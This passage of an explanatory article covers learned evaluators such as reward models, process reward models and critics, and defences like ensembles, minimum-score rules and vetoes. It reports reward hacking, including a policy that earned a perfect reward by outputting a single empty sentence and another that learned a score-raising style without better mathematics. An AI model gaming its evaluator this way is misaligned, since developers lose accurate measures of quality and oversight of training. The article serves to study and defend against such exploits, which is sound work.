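# Ensembles and minimum-score flagging as defences for learned evaluators

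## Learned evaluators, and how their scores are exploited

A learned evaluator is a model that scores the outputs of another model. Some developers train one for the purpose, while others prompt a general-purpose language model to judge. The score stands in for a slower or more expensive assessment, such as an expert's verdict on a proof. Developers use these scores to choose among several outputs and to train the model that produces them, which researchers call the policy. Both uses tend to widen the gap between the score and the quality it is meant to measure. Much of the research concerns mathematics, because a program can check final answers and researchers can use the results to measure that gap.

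### One solution, three evaluators

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), a stress test of such evaluators, gives a short example solution with three steps: a = 2 · 3 = 6; b = 5 − 1 = 4; a + b = 10.

A reward model is a learned evaluator whose scores developers use for training or for choosing among outputs. The simplest kind, an outcome reward model, reads the problem and the whole solution and gives one score. A process reward model (PRM) reads the same text but scores each step. A critic is a second evaluator that developers add to check the first. It is often a general language model that receives the problem, the solution and an instruction, and responds with text from which a program extracts a score. Shihab and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as the critic and told it to output 1.0 if every step was correct and 0.0 if it found a flaw.

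Suppose a second solution contains a slip: b = 5 − 1 = 3, and so a + b = 9. The three evaluators might respond like this (the scores are illustrative):

| Evaluator | Correct solution | Solution with the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| PRM, step by step | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.98, 0.12, 0.30 |
| Critic | 1.0 | 0.0 |

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a PRM scores each step of a solution. A special marker follows each step, and a small extra layer uses the network's internal state at that marker to produce one value for "correct" and one for "incorrect". A standard formula converts the two values into a probability that the step is correct.

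What this probability refers to varies between models. In some PRMs it is the chance that the step itself is right. In others it is the chance that a solution which begins this way will end in the right answer. The step scores then have to become one score, and researchers do this differently too. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, took the last step's score for the Skywork PRMs, which estimate the chance of success, and the lowest step's score for a Qwen PRM, which locates the first error. Shihab and colleagues averaged over the steps for every PRM they tested, including the same Qwen model. For the solution with the slip, those rules give 0.30, 0.12 and 0.47. (Taking the lowest *step* score inside one PRM is a separate matter from taking the lowest score among several evaluators.)

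Scoring the steps is worthwhile because a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had mathematicians look for the earliest error in solutions written by language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 51.8% did on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. An evaluator that checks only the answer would reward all of them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early comparison, found that reward models trained on step labels picked better solutions out of 500 candidates than reward models trained on outcomes did. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model critic whose verdict is a single number can also check the steps in its own reasoning before it judges the answer.

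### Why selection and training find the evaluator's errors

Best-of-n is the simpler of the two uses and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy samples n outputs for the same problem, the evaluator scores each one, and the output with the highest score is selected.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates outputs, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy generates a group of outputs for each problem. The algorithm then rates each output by how far its score is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

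An evaluator's score can be written as s = q + e, where q is the output's true quality and e is the evaluator's error. Even if the errors average zero over all outputs, they don't average zero over the outputs that score highest. An output can come top because q is high or because e is high, and most top outputs have some of both. So the highest-scoring output is more likely than a typical one to be overrated. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

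A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the size of the effect. Its subject is candidate revisions to an AI system, but the arithmetic carries over to any noisy score:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κₙ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance due to real differences in quality, and κₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. If half of the variance is error, the evaluator overrates the highest-scoring of 4 outputs by about half a standard deviation on average, and the highest-scoring of 32 by about one.

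Overrating alone does little harm. In this simple model, the winner's true quality also rises with n, though more slowly than its score. But if the errors are concentrated at the top of the range, so that mediocre outputs get the very highest scores, true quality rises at first as n grows and then falls, while the score keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold.

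Not all real evaluators behave this way. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) drew up to 32 solutions per problem from a small Qwen model and used different scoring signals to choose among them. As the number of solutions grew, accuracy fell 5.7 points below its peak when the signal came from embeddings of the written steps, but kept rising, by 7.7 points in total, when it came from a classifier fitted to the model's internal activations. The uncertainty bands are wide, and Balaji makes no firm claim about which signal is best.

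The kind of error an evaluator makes matters more in training than the amount. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, deliberately degraded an answer-checking program and used it both to select among answers from a one-billion-parameter model and to train the model. Best-of-32 solved 77.2% of problems with a perfect checker, but 53.1% when Hou reversed 10% of the verdicts at random. Training with the same faulty checker lost nothing measurable, with two runs keeping 91% and 106% of the gain from a perfect checker, because random mistakes largely cancel over many groups and updates.

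Then Hou replaced the checker with one that checked only the answer's format. Best-of-32 was hardly better than picking a solution at random (21.3% against 20.9%), and training kept just 30% and 16% of the gain, although 97% of the outputs were well formed. The experiment used one small model and two runs per setting, but the reason for the difference is clear. Errors that always favour the same feature do not cancel out, so the policy can learn to produce that feature.

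Reward hacking occurs when an evaluator's score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Even if nobody intends it, ordinary training will produce reward hacking whenever exploiting a weakness in the evaluator is easier than improving quality.

### A PRM as the only reward

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition for school students. The only reward was a PRM's score, but they also tracked the share of correct answers.

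With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had converged on one output for every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so the lowest step score in the output is perfect.

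The Skywork case is less obvious because the policy did write out elaborate mathematics. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematical content. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%. In a separate test on the larger Skywork PRM, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the reward by only 0.02 on average, so a drop of this size points to a style that the policy had learned in training.

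Tiwari and colleagues label the other 57% a content component. This should not be mistaken for better mathematics, because accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4%.

The result may depend partly on the setup, because the policy was small and the problems were so far beyond it that it could almost never earn a high score by solving them. A stronger policy might have diverged less. However, Gadetsky and colleagues, who trained several policies with PRM rewards, also report rapid reward hacking with a conventionally trained PRM. Their own PRM, which learns without human labels, led to fewer and milder failures, and one policy ended up 4% more accurate than when the reward was a check of the final answer. A PRM can therefore be a useful reward, but it is still a learned model that can be exploited, as *VeriGate* (2026) also stresses, whereas a trustworthy check of the final answer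 is much harder to fool.

### Correct, overrated, altered

Three questions about an output are easy to run together. Is it correct? Is its score too high? Did someone, or some training process, alter it to raise the score? The little sum from earlier shows how the answers can come apart (scores again illustrative):

| Output | Correct? | Score too high? | Altered to raise the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
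| The three-step solution, scored 0.95 | yes | no | no |
| The solution with the slip, scored 0.90 | no | yes | no |
| The three-step solution with needless restatements, whose score rises from 0.80 to 0.92 | yes | yes, against its score before the change | yes |
| The same padded solution, whose score falls to 0.75 | yes | no | yes |

The output can be checked for correctness against an answer key. Whether its score is too high depends on the comparison. In the third row, 0.92 is not unreasonable for a correct solution, but sentences that added nothing raised the score by 0.12. Neither the answer key nor the score is enough on its own to determine whether anyone altered the output, because that depends on the output's history.

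A flag marks an output as suspect, so that the developer drops it, penalises it or checks it again. A detector of alterations should flag the padded solution, even though its answer, 10, is right. It should also let the second row through, because that solution is wrong but honest, meaning only that nobody altered or optimised it to exploit the evaluator. A developer who wants to remove wrong answers needs a different test.

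### Counting what a detector catches

Suppose a detector examines 100 attacked outputs and 100 honest ones, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Honest | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked outputs that the detector flags, here 30%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest outputs that it flags, here 10%. Neither number means much without the other, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR and an FPR of 100%.

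Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each output and flag those above a cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a random attacked output gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

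The table allows a rough calculation of the AUROC. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one attacked and one honest output. On the flag alone, the attacked output looks more suspect in 30 × 90 = 2,700 pairs, and the two tie in 6,600 because both are flagged or neither is. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (2,700 + 3,300) / 10,000 = 0.60. The full suspicion scores would break the ties and could raise or lower this figure. Two detectors with the same AUROC can also differ considerably at the low false positive rates that a working system needs, so the AUROC should appear alongside the TPR and FPR at the chosen cut-off.

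Ensemble flagging defends against such attacks by scoring each output with two evaluators and keeping the lower score. It flags the output if that score crosses a threshold the developer set using honest outputs.

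## Taking the lowest of several scores

An ensemble is a group of evaluators that score the same output. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both need one number per output, so a developer who uses an ensemble needs a rule for combining the scores. The rule matters most when the evaluators disagree, because one of them may be overrating the output.

### Three rules

Suppose k evaluators give an output the scores s₁, …, sₖ. The simplest rule is the mean:

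mean = (s₁ + … + sₖ) / k

The conservative minimum is the lowest score that any of them gives:

minimum = min(s₁, …, sₖ)

Using the minimum as the reward also goes by the name of worst-case optimisation. The third rule starts from the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

penalised mean = mean − λ · [(s₁ − mean)² + … + (sₖ − mean)²] / k

The term after λ is the variance of the scores, and the developer chooses λ to set how much disagreement costs. Here is how the rules treat two outputs (invented scores, with λ = 0.5):

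| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.750 | 0.70 | 0.749 |
| Output B | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.760 | 0.45 | 0.735 |

The mean selects B, and the other two rules select A. Whether A is the better choice depends on why evaluator 3 gave B a low score. It may have detected a real flaw that the others missed, or it may have misjudged a good solution, and the scores would be the same in both cases.

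With only two evaluators, the minimum is also a mean with a penalty. For any two numbers a and b,

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

so the minimum is the mean less half the gap between the scores. A gap of 0.1 costs the output 0.05, and a gap of 0.6 costs it 0.3. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 would take off about 0.001 and 0.045. On a scale from 0 to 1, the minimum is therefore much the harsher rule unless λ is large.

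### What the minimum guarantees

As before, each score is the output's true quality plus an error, so sᵢ = q + eᵢ. If at least one evaluator does not overrate the output, that evaluator's score is at most q, and so is the minimum. It can be a different evaluator for each output, and nobody needs to know which one it is.

The mean and the penalised mean offer less protection than the minimum. Suppose one of five evaluators overrates an output by b and the other four are exactly right. The minimum stays at q. The mean rises by b/5, so a policy that can keep raising b can keep raising its reward. The penalised mean, with λ = 0.5, changes by 0.2b − 0.08b², which is positive until b reaches 2.5 and negative after that, so the rule still rewards small exploits.

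If the faulty evaluator instead underrates the output by b, the mean falls by b/5, but the minimum falls by b. One overly strict or inaccurate evaluator is therefore enough to give a good output a low score. The guarantee also fails when all five evaluators overrate the same output, because the minimum is then too high by the smallest of the five errors.

The idea and its main weakness were both known well before anyone tried it on language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, lists "multiple rewards" among its preliminary ideas against reward hacking. The rewards could be different physical implementations of one function or different proxies for one informal goal, and a designer could combine them by averaging, taking the minimum or taking quantiles. The proposal is one short paragraph with no experiment, and it ends with a warning that some bad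 behaviours may affect all the reward functions in a correlated way. This could happen with the cleaning robot described elsewhere in the paper, which closes its eyes so as not to see any mess. Two reward functions that both relied on its camera would both score the room as clean.

The mean also has a guarantee, but it rests on different assumptions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers a policy trained as well as possible on the mean of n reward models, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. It proves that the gap between this policy's true reward and what training on a perfect reward model would give shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves the gap. The proof requires the reward models to be independent draws whose errors cancel out on average for every output. If they all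 tend to overrate long answers, for instance, the errors don't cancel and the result does not apply.

Taking the minimum doesn't rely on errors cancelling, as averaging does, but no comparable result shows that it converges on the true score as evaluators are added. If the errors are independent and average zero, adding evaluators makes the mean more accurate but tends to push the minimum further below the true score.

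### An early test with five reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules on language models. Human judgments of quality are expensive, so they treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of responses to everyday instructions. They then used these smaller models either to select a 1.4-billion-parameter policy's outputs or to train the policy.

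Each ensemble had five of these small models, trained on the same data with the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In one version of the experiment, the models were trained on the gold model's own labels. In another, the researchers reversed 25% of those labels, because human annotators disagree with one another at roughly that rate.

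In best-of-n tests with n up to 12,500, the responses selected by an ensemble scored up to about 30% higher on the gold model than those selected by a single small model, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The mean achieved gains of this size too, although people usually cite these figures in favour of conservative rules. With noisy labels and n at its maximum, the mean's selections beat those of a single reward model on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the penalised mean. These differences are smaller than the variation among single reward models, so most of the benefit came from having five models instead of one.

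The conservative rules did have one advantage. With noisy labels, the gold score of the selections eventually started to fall as n grew under the mean, but not under the minimum or the penalised mean.

In this experiment, some of the five reward models led to falling gold scores when used alone, and others did not. Their loss on held-out data did not predict which models would cause a fall, and the model with the worst loss was one that did not. It would therefore have been difficult for a developer to pick out one good model to use instead of an ensemble.

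Training was harder on the ensembles than selection. Coste and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran it with and without a KL penalty. This penalty lowers the reward for outputs that the new policy produces with much higher probability than the original policy did:

reward used in training = score − β · log(new probability / original probability)

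Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation (a falling gold score while the reward rises) but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which restricted the policy considerably.

The researchers also tracked how much the five models disagreed during training. With correct labels, the variance of the models' scores almost tripled when the policy trained on their mean. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold under the mean but by only about 20% under the penalised mean. This fits the explanation that a policy trained on the mean drifts towards outputs that some of the models overrate, and that a penalty on disagreement lowers the reward for those outputs.

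The experiment provides limited evidence about current evaluators. The ground truth was itself a learned model, the reward models were tiny by today's standards, and none of them judged the steps of a mathematical argument. The five models also had the same pretraining and the same data, so they could share many errors. Conservative rules alone did not stop overoptimisation in PPO, which suggests that training found some outputs that all five overrated.

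### The cost to honest outputs

The minimum lowers the scores of honest outputs too, because even good evaluators do not agree exactly. A simple model shows by how much.

Take honest outputs of the same quality, and suppose that two evaluators' scores for them follow normal distributions with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let r be the correlation between the two scores. The calculation uses the identity from earlier, in which the minimum is the mean of the two scores less half the gap between them:

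1. The mean of the two scores is μ on average, so any reduction comes from the gap.
2. The difference s₁ − s₂ is normal, with mean zero and variance σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r).
3. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The average gap is therefore √(2/π) · σ√(2(1 − r)) = 2σ√((1 − r)/π).
4. Half of this is the average reduction:

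average reduction = σ√((1 − r)/π)

For more than two equally correlated evaluators, the reduction is κₖ · σ√(1 − r). The factor κₖ is the same as in the winner's curse formula because taking the lowest of several scores is the mirror image of taking the highest.

| Correlation r | Reduction with two evaluators | Reduction with five evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56σ | 1.16σ |
| 0.5 | 0.40σ | 0.82σ |
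| 0.8 | 0.25σ | 0.52σ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, taking the lower of two evaluators' scores lowers the average honest output's score by 0.056 when the evaluators are uncorrelated and by 0.025 when their correlation is 0.8.

A small reduction may look like good news, but the protection shrinks along with it. When r is positive, each evaluator's error can be split into a part c that both have in common and a part uᵢ of its own. The common part accounts for a share r of the variance. Then

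min(s₁, s₂) = q + c + min(u₁, u₂)

Taking the minimum affects only the independent errors, u₁ and u₂. These errors are why it lowers the scores of honest outputs, and they are also the only errors the second evaluator can correct. At r = 0.8, four fifths of the error variance comes from the shared error c, which the minimum leaves unchanged. At r = 1, both evaluators give the same score, so adding the second neither lowers the scores of honest outputs nor corrects any errors.

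Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't affect best-of-n, which compares outputs with one another, or GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. But if the developer compares the minimum with a fixed threshold chosen for a single evaluator, more of the honest outputs will fall below it.

Taking the lowest score can also reduce some valid solutions' scores more than others. Two evaluators might agree closely on routine solutions but disagree about an unusual, valid one. The unusual solution's score would then drop more, and training on the minimum would discourage it.

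The minimum also has more random error than the mean in this model, which is another reason to doubt that it is always the safer choice. After setting aside the average reduction, the error variance is σ²(1 − (1 − r)/π) for the minimum and σ²(1 + r)/2 for the mean. With uncorrelated evaluators, these are 0.68σ² and 0.50σ². When the errors are normal, equally large and unrelated to quality, the mean contains all the information about quality in the two scores, and no other rule selects better outputs on average.

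The case for the minimum therefore depends on a different kind of error, in which one evaluator occasionally scores an output far too high while the others do not. Ordinary honest outputs may cause few such errors, but training will push a policy towards outputs that cause them, and a person trying to fool the evaluator will look for them.

### Scores need a common scale

So far, a score of 0.8 has meant the same thing whichever evaluator gave it. For many reward models this is false.

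Developers often train reward models on pairs of responses, with a label for the one that people preferred. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to every score for a given prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the training data cannot determine whether the scores should be around 0 or around 10. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that this arbitrary constant can differ between prompts and between models, which makes a minimum or a median across models meaningless.

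An example with two responses to one prompt shows the problem:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Minimum | Model 2 plus 10 | New mean | New minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Response B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 7 | 1 |

At first, the minimum and the mean both select B. Adding 10 to model 2's scores doesn't change which response it rates higher or by how much, but the minimum now selects A. Model 2's scores are never the lower ones, so they no longer affect the minimum's choice. The mean still selects B because the constant raises both means equally.

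Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small term to the training objective that penalises the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls each pair towards symmetry around zero. In the example, model 2's scores of 10 and 13 would move towards −1.5 and 1.5, and model 1's scores of 2 and 1 towards 0.5 and −0.5. The minimum would then select B whatever the original constants were. Reward models trained on labels for individual outputs, such as "factual" or "not factual", do not need this correction because the labels fix the scale.

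A developer who cannot retrain the models can rescale their scores instead. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) subtract each evaluator's average from its scores and divide by a measure of their spread, estimating both on data they keep separate from the final test. They warn that this does not remove differences between prompts. For example, an evaluator could be generous on geometry and strict on algebra and still have the right average. They also warn that converting scores to ranks does not by itself make them comparable. When the raw scores are not evenly spaced, they suggest fitting each evaluator's scores to a common target on held-out data.

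Scores from different PRMs may not be comparable even when they share a range. Most PRMs produce probabilities between 0 and 1, but they differ in what the probability refers to and in how the step scores are combined into one, as the previous section explained. If two PRMs follow different conventions, the minimum will tend to come from the one whose convention gives lower numbers, even if neither PRM has made an error.

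### When one evaluator answers only 0 or 1

The scale problem takes a special form when one evaluator gives only two scores, as Shihab and colleagues instructed their critic to do. Let p be a PRM's score, between 0 and 1, and c the critic's verdict. Then:

- if c = 1, the minimum is p;
- if c = 0, the minimum is 0.

The critic can only pass an output or set its score to 0. It cannot lower a score slightly to reflect doubt, and it does not affect the ranking of the outputs it passes. The correct three-step solution keeps its average step score of 0.96, while the solution with the slip drops from 0.47 to 0.

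The formula for normal scores does not describe how far the scores of honest outputs fall in this case. If the critic wrongly rejects 10% of honest outputs, and those outputs have an average PRM score of 0.9, the average over all honest outputs falls by 0.09. This drop comes entirely from the rejected outputs, whose scores fall to zero.

In GRPO, a veto can also remove the training signal. If the critic rejects every output in a group, they all score 0 and none is above average, so the policy learns nothing from that group. If the critic passes every output, the PRM alone determines the reward, and the policy can exploit it with any output the critic accepts. A critic that checked only for incorrect steps might well pass the single empty sentence that earned a perfect reward in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment.

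Standardising the scores, which helps with ordinary evaluators, can make things worse here. Suppose the critic passes 90% of outputs. Its verdicts then have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so a pass becomes +0.33 and a rejection becomes −3. The minimum can never exceed +0.33, so it hides any differences between PRM scores above that level. If the PRM's standardised scores are normal and unrelated to the critic's verdicts, about 37% of the outputs that pass will tie for first place, and best-of-n must choose among them at random. It is simpler to treat such a critic as a separate check and leave the PRM's scores as they are.

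### Six rules on the same candidates

An August 2026 paper by Afrin and Shihab, who also worked on *EST-PRM*, directly compares six ways to combine five reward models, though its main subject is a theory of correlated errors. Three of the reward models are versions of one small model, DeBERTa. The other two are built on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion.

A small language model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote 32 candidate solutions to each of 320 grade-school problems from GSM8K. The researchers used 200 of the problems to set up the rules and for other checks, and kept 120 for the test. Every rule had to select one of the same 32 candidates for each test problem, and a selection counted as correct if its final answer was right. The paper reports shares, which correspond to these counts:

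| Rule | How it uses the five scores | Correct selections out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | Keeps only the reward model that did best on separate data | 9 |
| CARE | Estimates influences that the reward models have in common and corrects for them | 11 |
| Mean | Weights all five equally | 12 |
| Minimum | Takes the lowest score | 13 |
| Penalised mean | Subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean | 13 |
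| Covariance weighting | Chooses weights that make the combined error vary as little as possible | 13 |

Taking the minimum score selected a correct solution on one more problem than taking the mean. No rule differed from the mean by more than chance could explain. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about two fewer correct selections to five more for covariance weighting, and from eight fewer to one more for the best single judge. At least one of the 32 candidates was correct on 44 of the 120 problems, and every rule failed to select a correct one on more than two thirds of those 44.

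The rules differed more clearly in how much they overrated the candidates they selected. The best single judge inflated those candidates' scores by 0.104 more than the mean did, with an interval from 0.067 to 0.144. Every rule except covariance weighting did worse than the mean on this measure, including the minimum, which is meant to prevent overrating. The measure compares a selected candidate's score with the typical score under the same rule, so lowering all the scores does not improve the minimum's result. That leaves its random error, which is larger than the mean's in the normal model above.

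Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced the inflation by 0.107, averaged over all possible choices of the single model. Coste and colleagues also found that going from one model to five mattered more than the choice of rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum worked less well overall than the other rules they tried.

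The comparison can't show which rule is best. It covers one set of problems and one weak generator, whose solutions were correct only 3% of the time. With 9 to 13 correct selections per rule, a real advantage of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The candidates were also ordinary samples, neither altered nor produced by a generator trained to exploit the reward models. Large errors in a single evaluator, which the minimum is best suited to stop, may therefore have been rare.

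## Rejecting an output when any one evaluator objects

The minimum can decide which outputs to accept as well as how much to reward them. Flagging every output whose minimum is below a threshold t gives each evaluator a veto, because

min(s₁, …, sₖ) ≥ t exactly when every sᵢ ≥ t

Output B in the previous section had scores of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.45. With t = 0.5, the third score alone is enough to flag it. Output A, whose lowest score was 0.70, passes.

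A veto discards some of the information in the scores, since 0.45 and 0.05 have the same effect when both fall below the threshold. But the scores no longer need a common scale, because the developer can give each evaluator its own threshold.

### The two error rates

Suppose that each evaluator wrongly accepts 30% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, and that the evaluators make their errors independently. A bad output passes only if all k evaluators accept it, which happens with probability 0.3ᵏ. A good output passes only if nobody objects, so the veto rejects a share 1 − 0.95ᵏ of the good ones. The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad:

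| Evaluators | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | Bad accepted, of 100 | Good rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 30 | 45 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 14.3% | 2.7 | 128 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 22.6% | 0.2 | 204 |

The first two extra evaluators reject 27 more bad outputs and 83 more good ones. The next two reject between two and three more bad outputs and another 75 good ones. A developer who draws dozens of candidates per problem may not mind the extra rejections, but one who pays a person to review every flag probably will. Real evaluators also miss some of the same bad outputs, so the share of bad outputs accepted usually falls more slowly than in the table.

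### Vetoes in proof checking

Researchers have tested the veto most directly on mathematical proofs, where a "bad" output is a flawed proof, whether or not anyone altered it to raise its score.

A single serious error invalidates a proof, so one correct objection should outweigh any number of approvals. Majority voting lets approvals outvote that objection. If each of five independent checks has a 30% chance of detecting an error, a majority detects it only 16% of the time, which is worse than a single check. At least one of the five detects it 83% of the time.

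Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof if any check reports an error. They use one language model for all the checks and compare three ways of arranging them:

- The simple version has the model read the whole proof n times. Random sampling makes the readings differ.
- The vertical version divides the proof into chunks of a fixed number of lines and runs one check per chunk. Each check receives the whole proof but looks for errors only in its own chunk.
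- The progressive version starts with a check of the whole proof, then checks each half, then each quarter. It drops a proof as soon as a round finds an error, so only the survivors get closer checks. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

Their main measure, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share a of correct proofs accepted and the share r of flawed proofs rejected.

balanced F1 = 2ar / (a + r)

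One set of measurements also gives the cost per proof:

| Model | Checks | Balanced F1 | Tokens, weighted by price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | one | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini | simple, 12 | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini | progressive, up to 7 | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | one | 0.52 | 3,089 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | simple, 12 | 0.77 | 40,667 | $0.0175 |
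| Qwen3-30B-A3B | progressive, up to 7 | 0.79 | 11,680 | $0.0049 |

The progressive version did about as well as 12 full readings while using between a fifth and a third of the tokens. Its advantage is greatest when most proofs are flawed, because it drops them early. The vertical version also found more errors than a single check once the chunks were small enough, though its results varied more between test sets. Majority voting barely changed the results.

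A balanced F1 of 0.87 requires both rates to be at least 77%, so GPT-5-mini still accepted at least 77% of the proofs that the test set labelled correct after 12 checks. If each check had independently rejected 5% of correct proofs, only 54% would have been accepted. Either each check wrongly rejected fewer than 5%, or the checks kept wrongly rejecting the same few proofs.

How many correct proofs the veto rejects depends heavily on the model. With a single check, strong and weak models accepted similar shares of correct proofs, but the strong models found many more errors. Progressive checking helped the weak models most, but it also made them reject more correct proofs.

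Huang and colleagues then read some of the rejections that were scored as mistakes on the test set. For GPT-5, 9 of 20 pointed to a serious error that the human annotators had missed, 9 to a minor one, and 2 were baseless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 13 of 15 were baseless. These samples are small, and the method's developers judged them. The wider results are also partly circular, because GPT-5 with progressive checking supplied the labels for one of the three test sets.

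A model can also keep revising an output until no evaluator objects. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro do this with proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The total score rose from 13 out of 42 without checking to 17 with 12 simple checks and 22 with progressive ones. False objections do extra damage in such a loop because the model may try to fix a solution that was already correct. The researchers saw this happen on another set of competition problems, although accuracy there still improved overall.

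The largest veto of this kind used 64 checks. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write proofs and to check them, and let it revise its proofs for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. If each check independently rejected 5% of correct proofs, fewer than 4% of correct proofs would pass all 64. Yet the proofs for the fully solved problems did pass, and expert graders accepted complete solutions to 5 of the 6 olympiad problems and 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Those proofs were unusual, though, because the model had learned to satisfy this kind of checker and the search had already revised many candidates in response to its objections.

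### What extra runs add

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, use the same veto but change what happens in each run. A language model first rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module cites are correct. A final call to the model, the calibrator, decides which objections count. This procedure runs k times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

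The researchers vary k, the number of runs, and plot recall (the share of known errors that the procedure flags) against precision (the share of its flags that match a known error). An extra run can add flags but never remove any, so recall cannot fall as k grows, while precision usually falls. They compare the procedure with the same model reading the original proof directly, also k times.

On 200 competition proofs from the Hard2Verify benchmark, both methods found around 90% of the faulty steps with eight runs, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs and raised several other objections per paper. Some of those objections may have been right, because the labels cover only the errors the authors disclosed.

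The third test used 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. One run of the modular method had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for direct reading. Extra runs raised the modular method's recall only to 0.71 and barely changed that of direct reading. If the modular runs had missed errors independently, two of them would have reached a recall of 0.88 (1 − 0.34²), so the extra runs must have missed most of the errors that a single run missed. To save money, all the runs in this test shared one rewritten version of each proof, which may have made them more alike. With only 16 proofs the figures are rough, but switching from direct reading to the modular method clearly raised recall more here than repeating either method did.

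### Asking for more than one objection

The simplest way to reduce false rejections is to require several objections. Requiring m of them means comparing the m-th lowest score with t instead of the lowest. For five independent evaluators with the error rates used earlier:

| Objections needed | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
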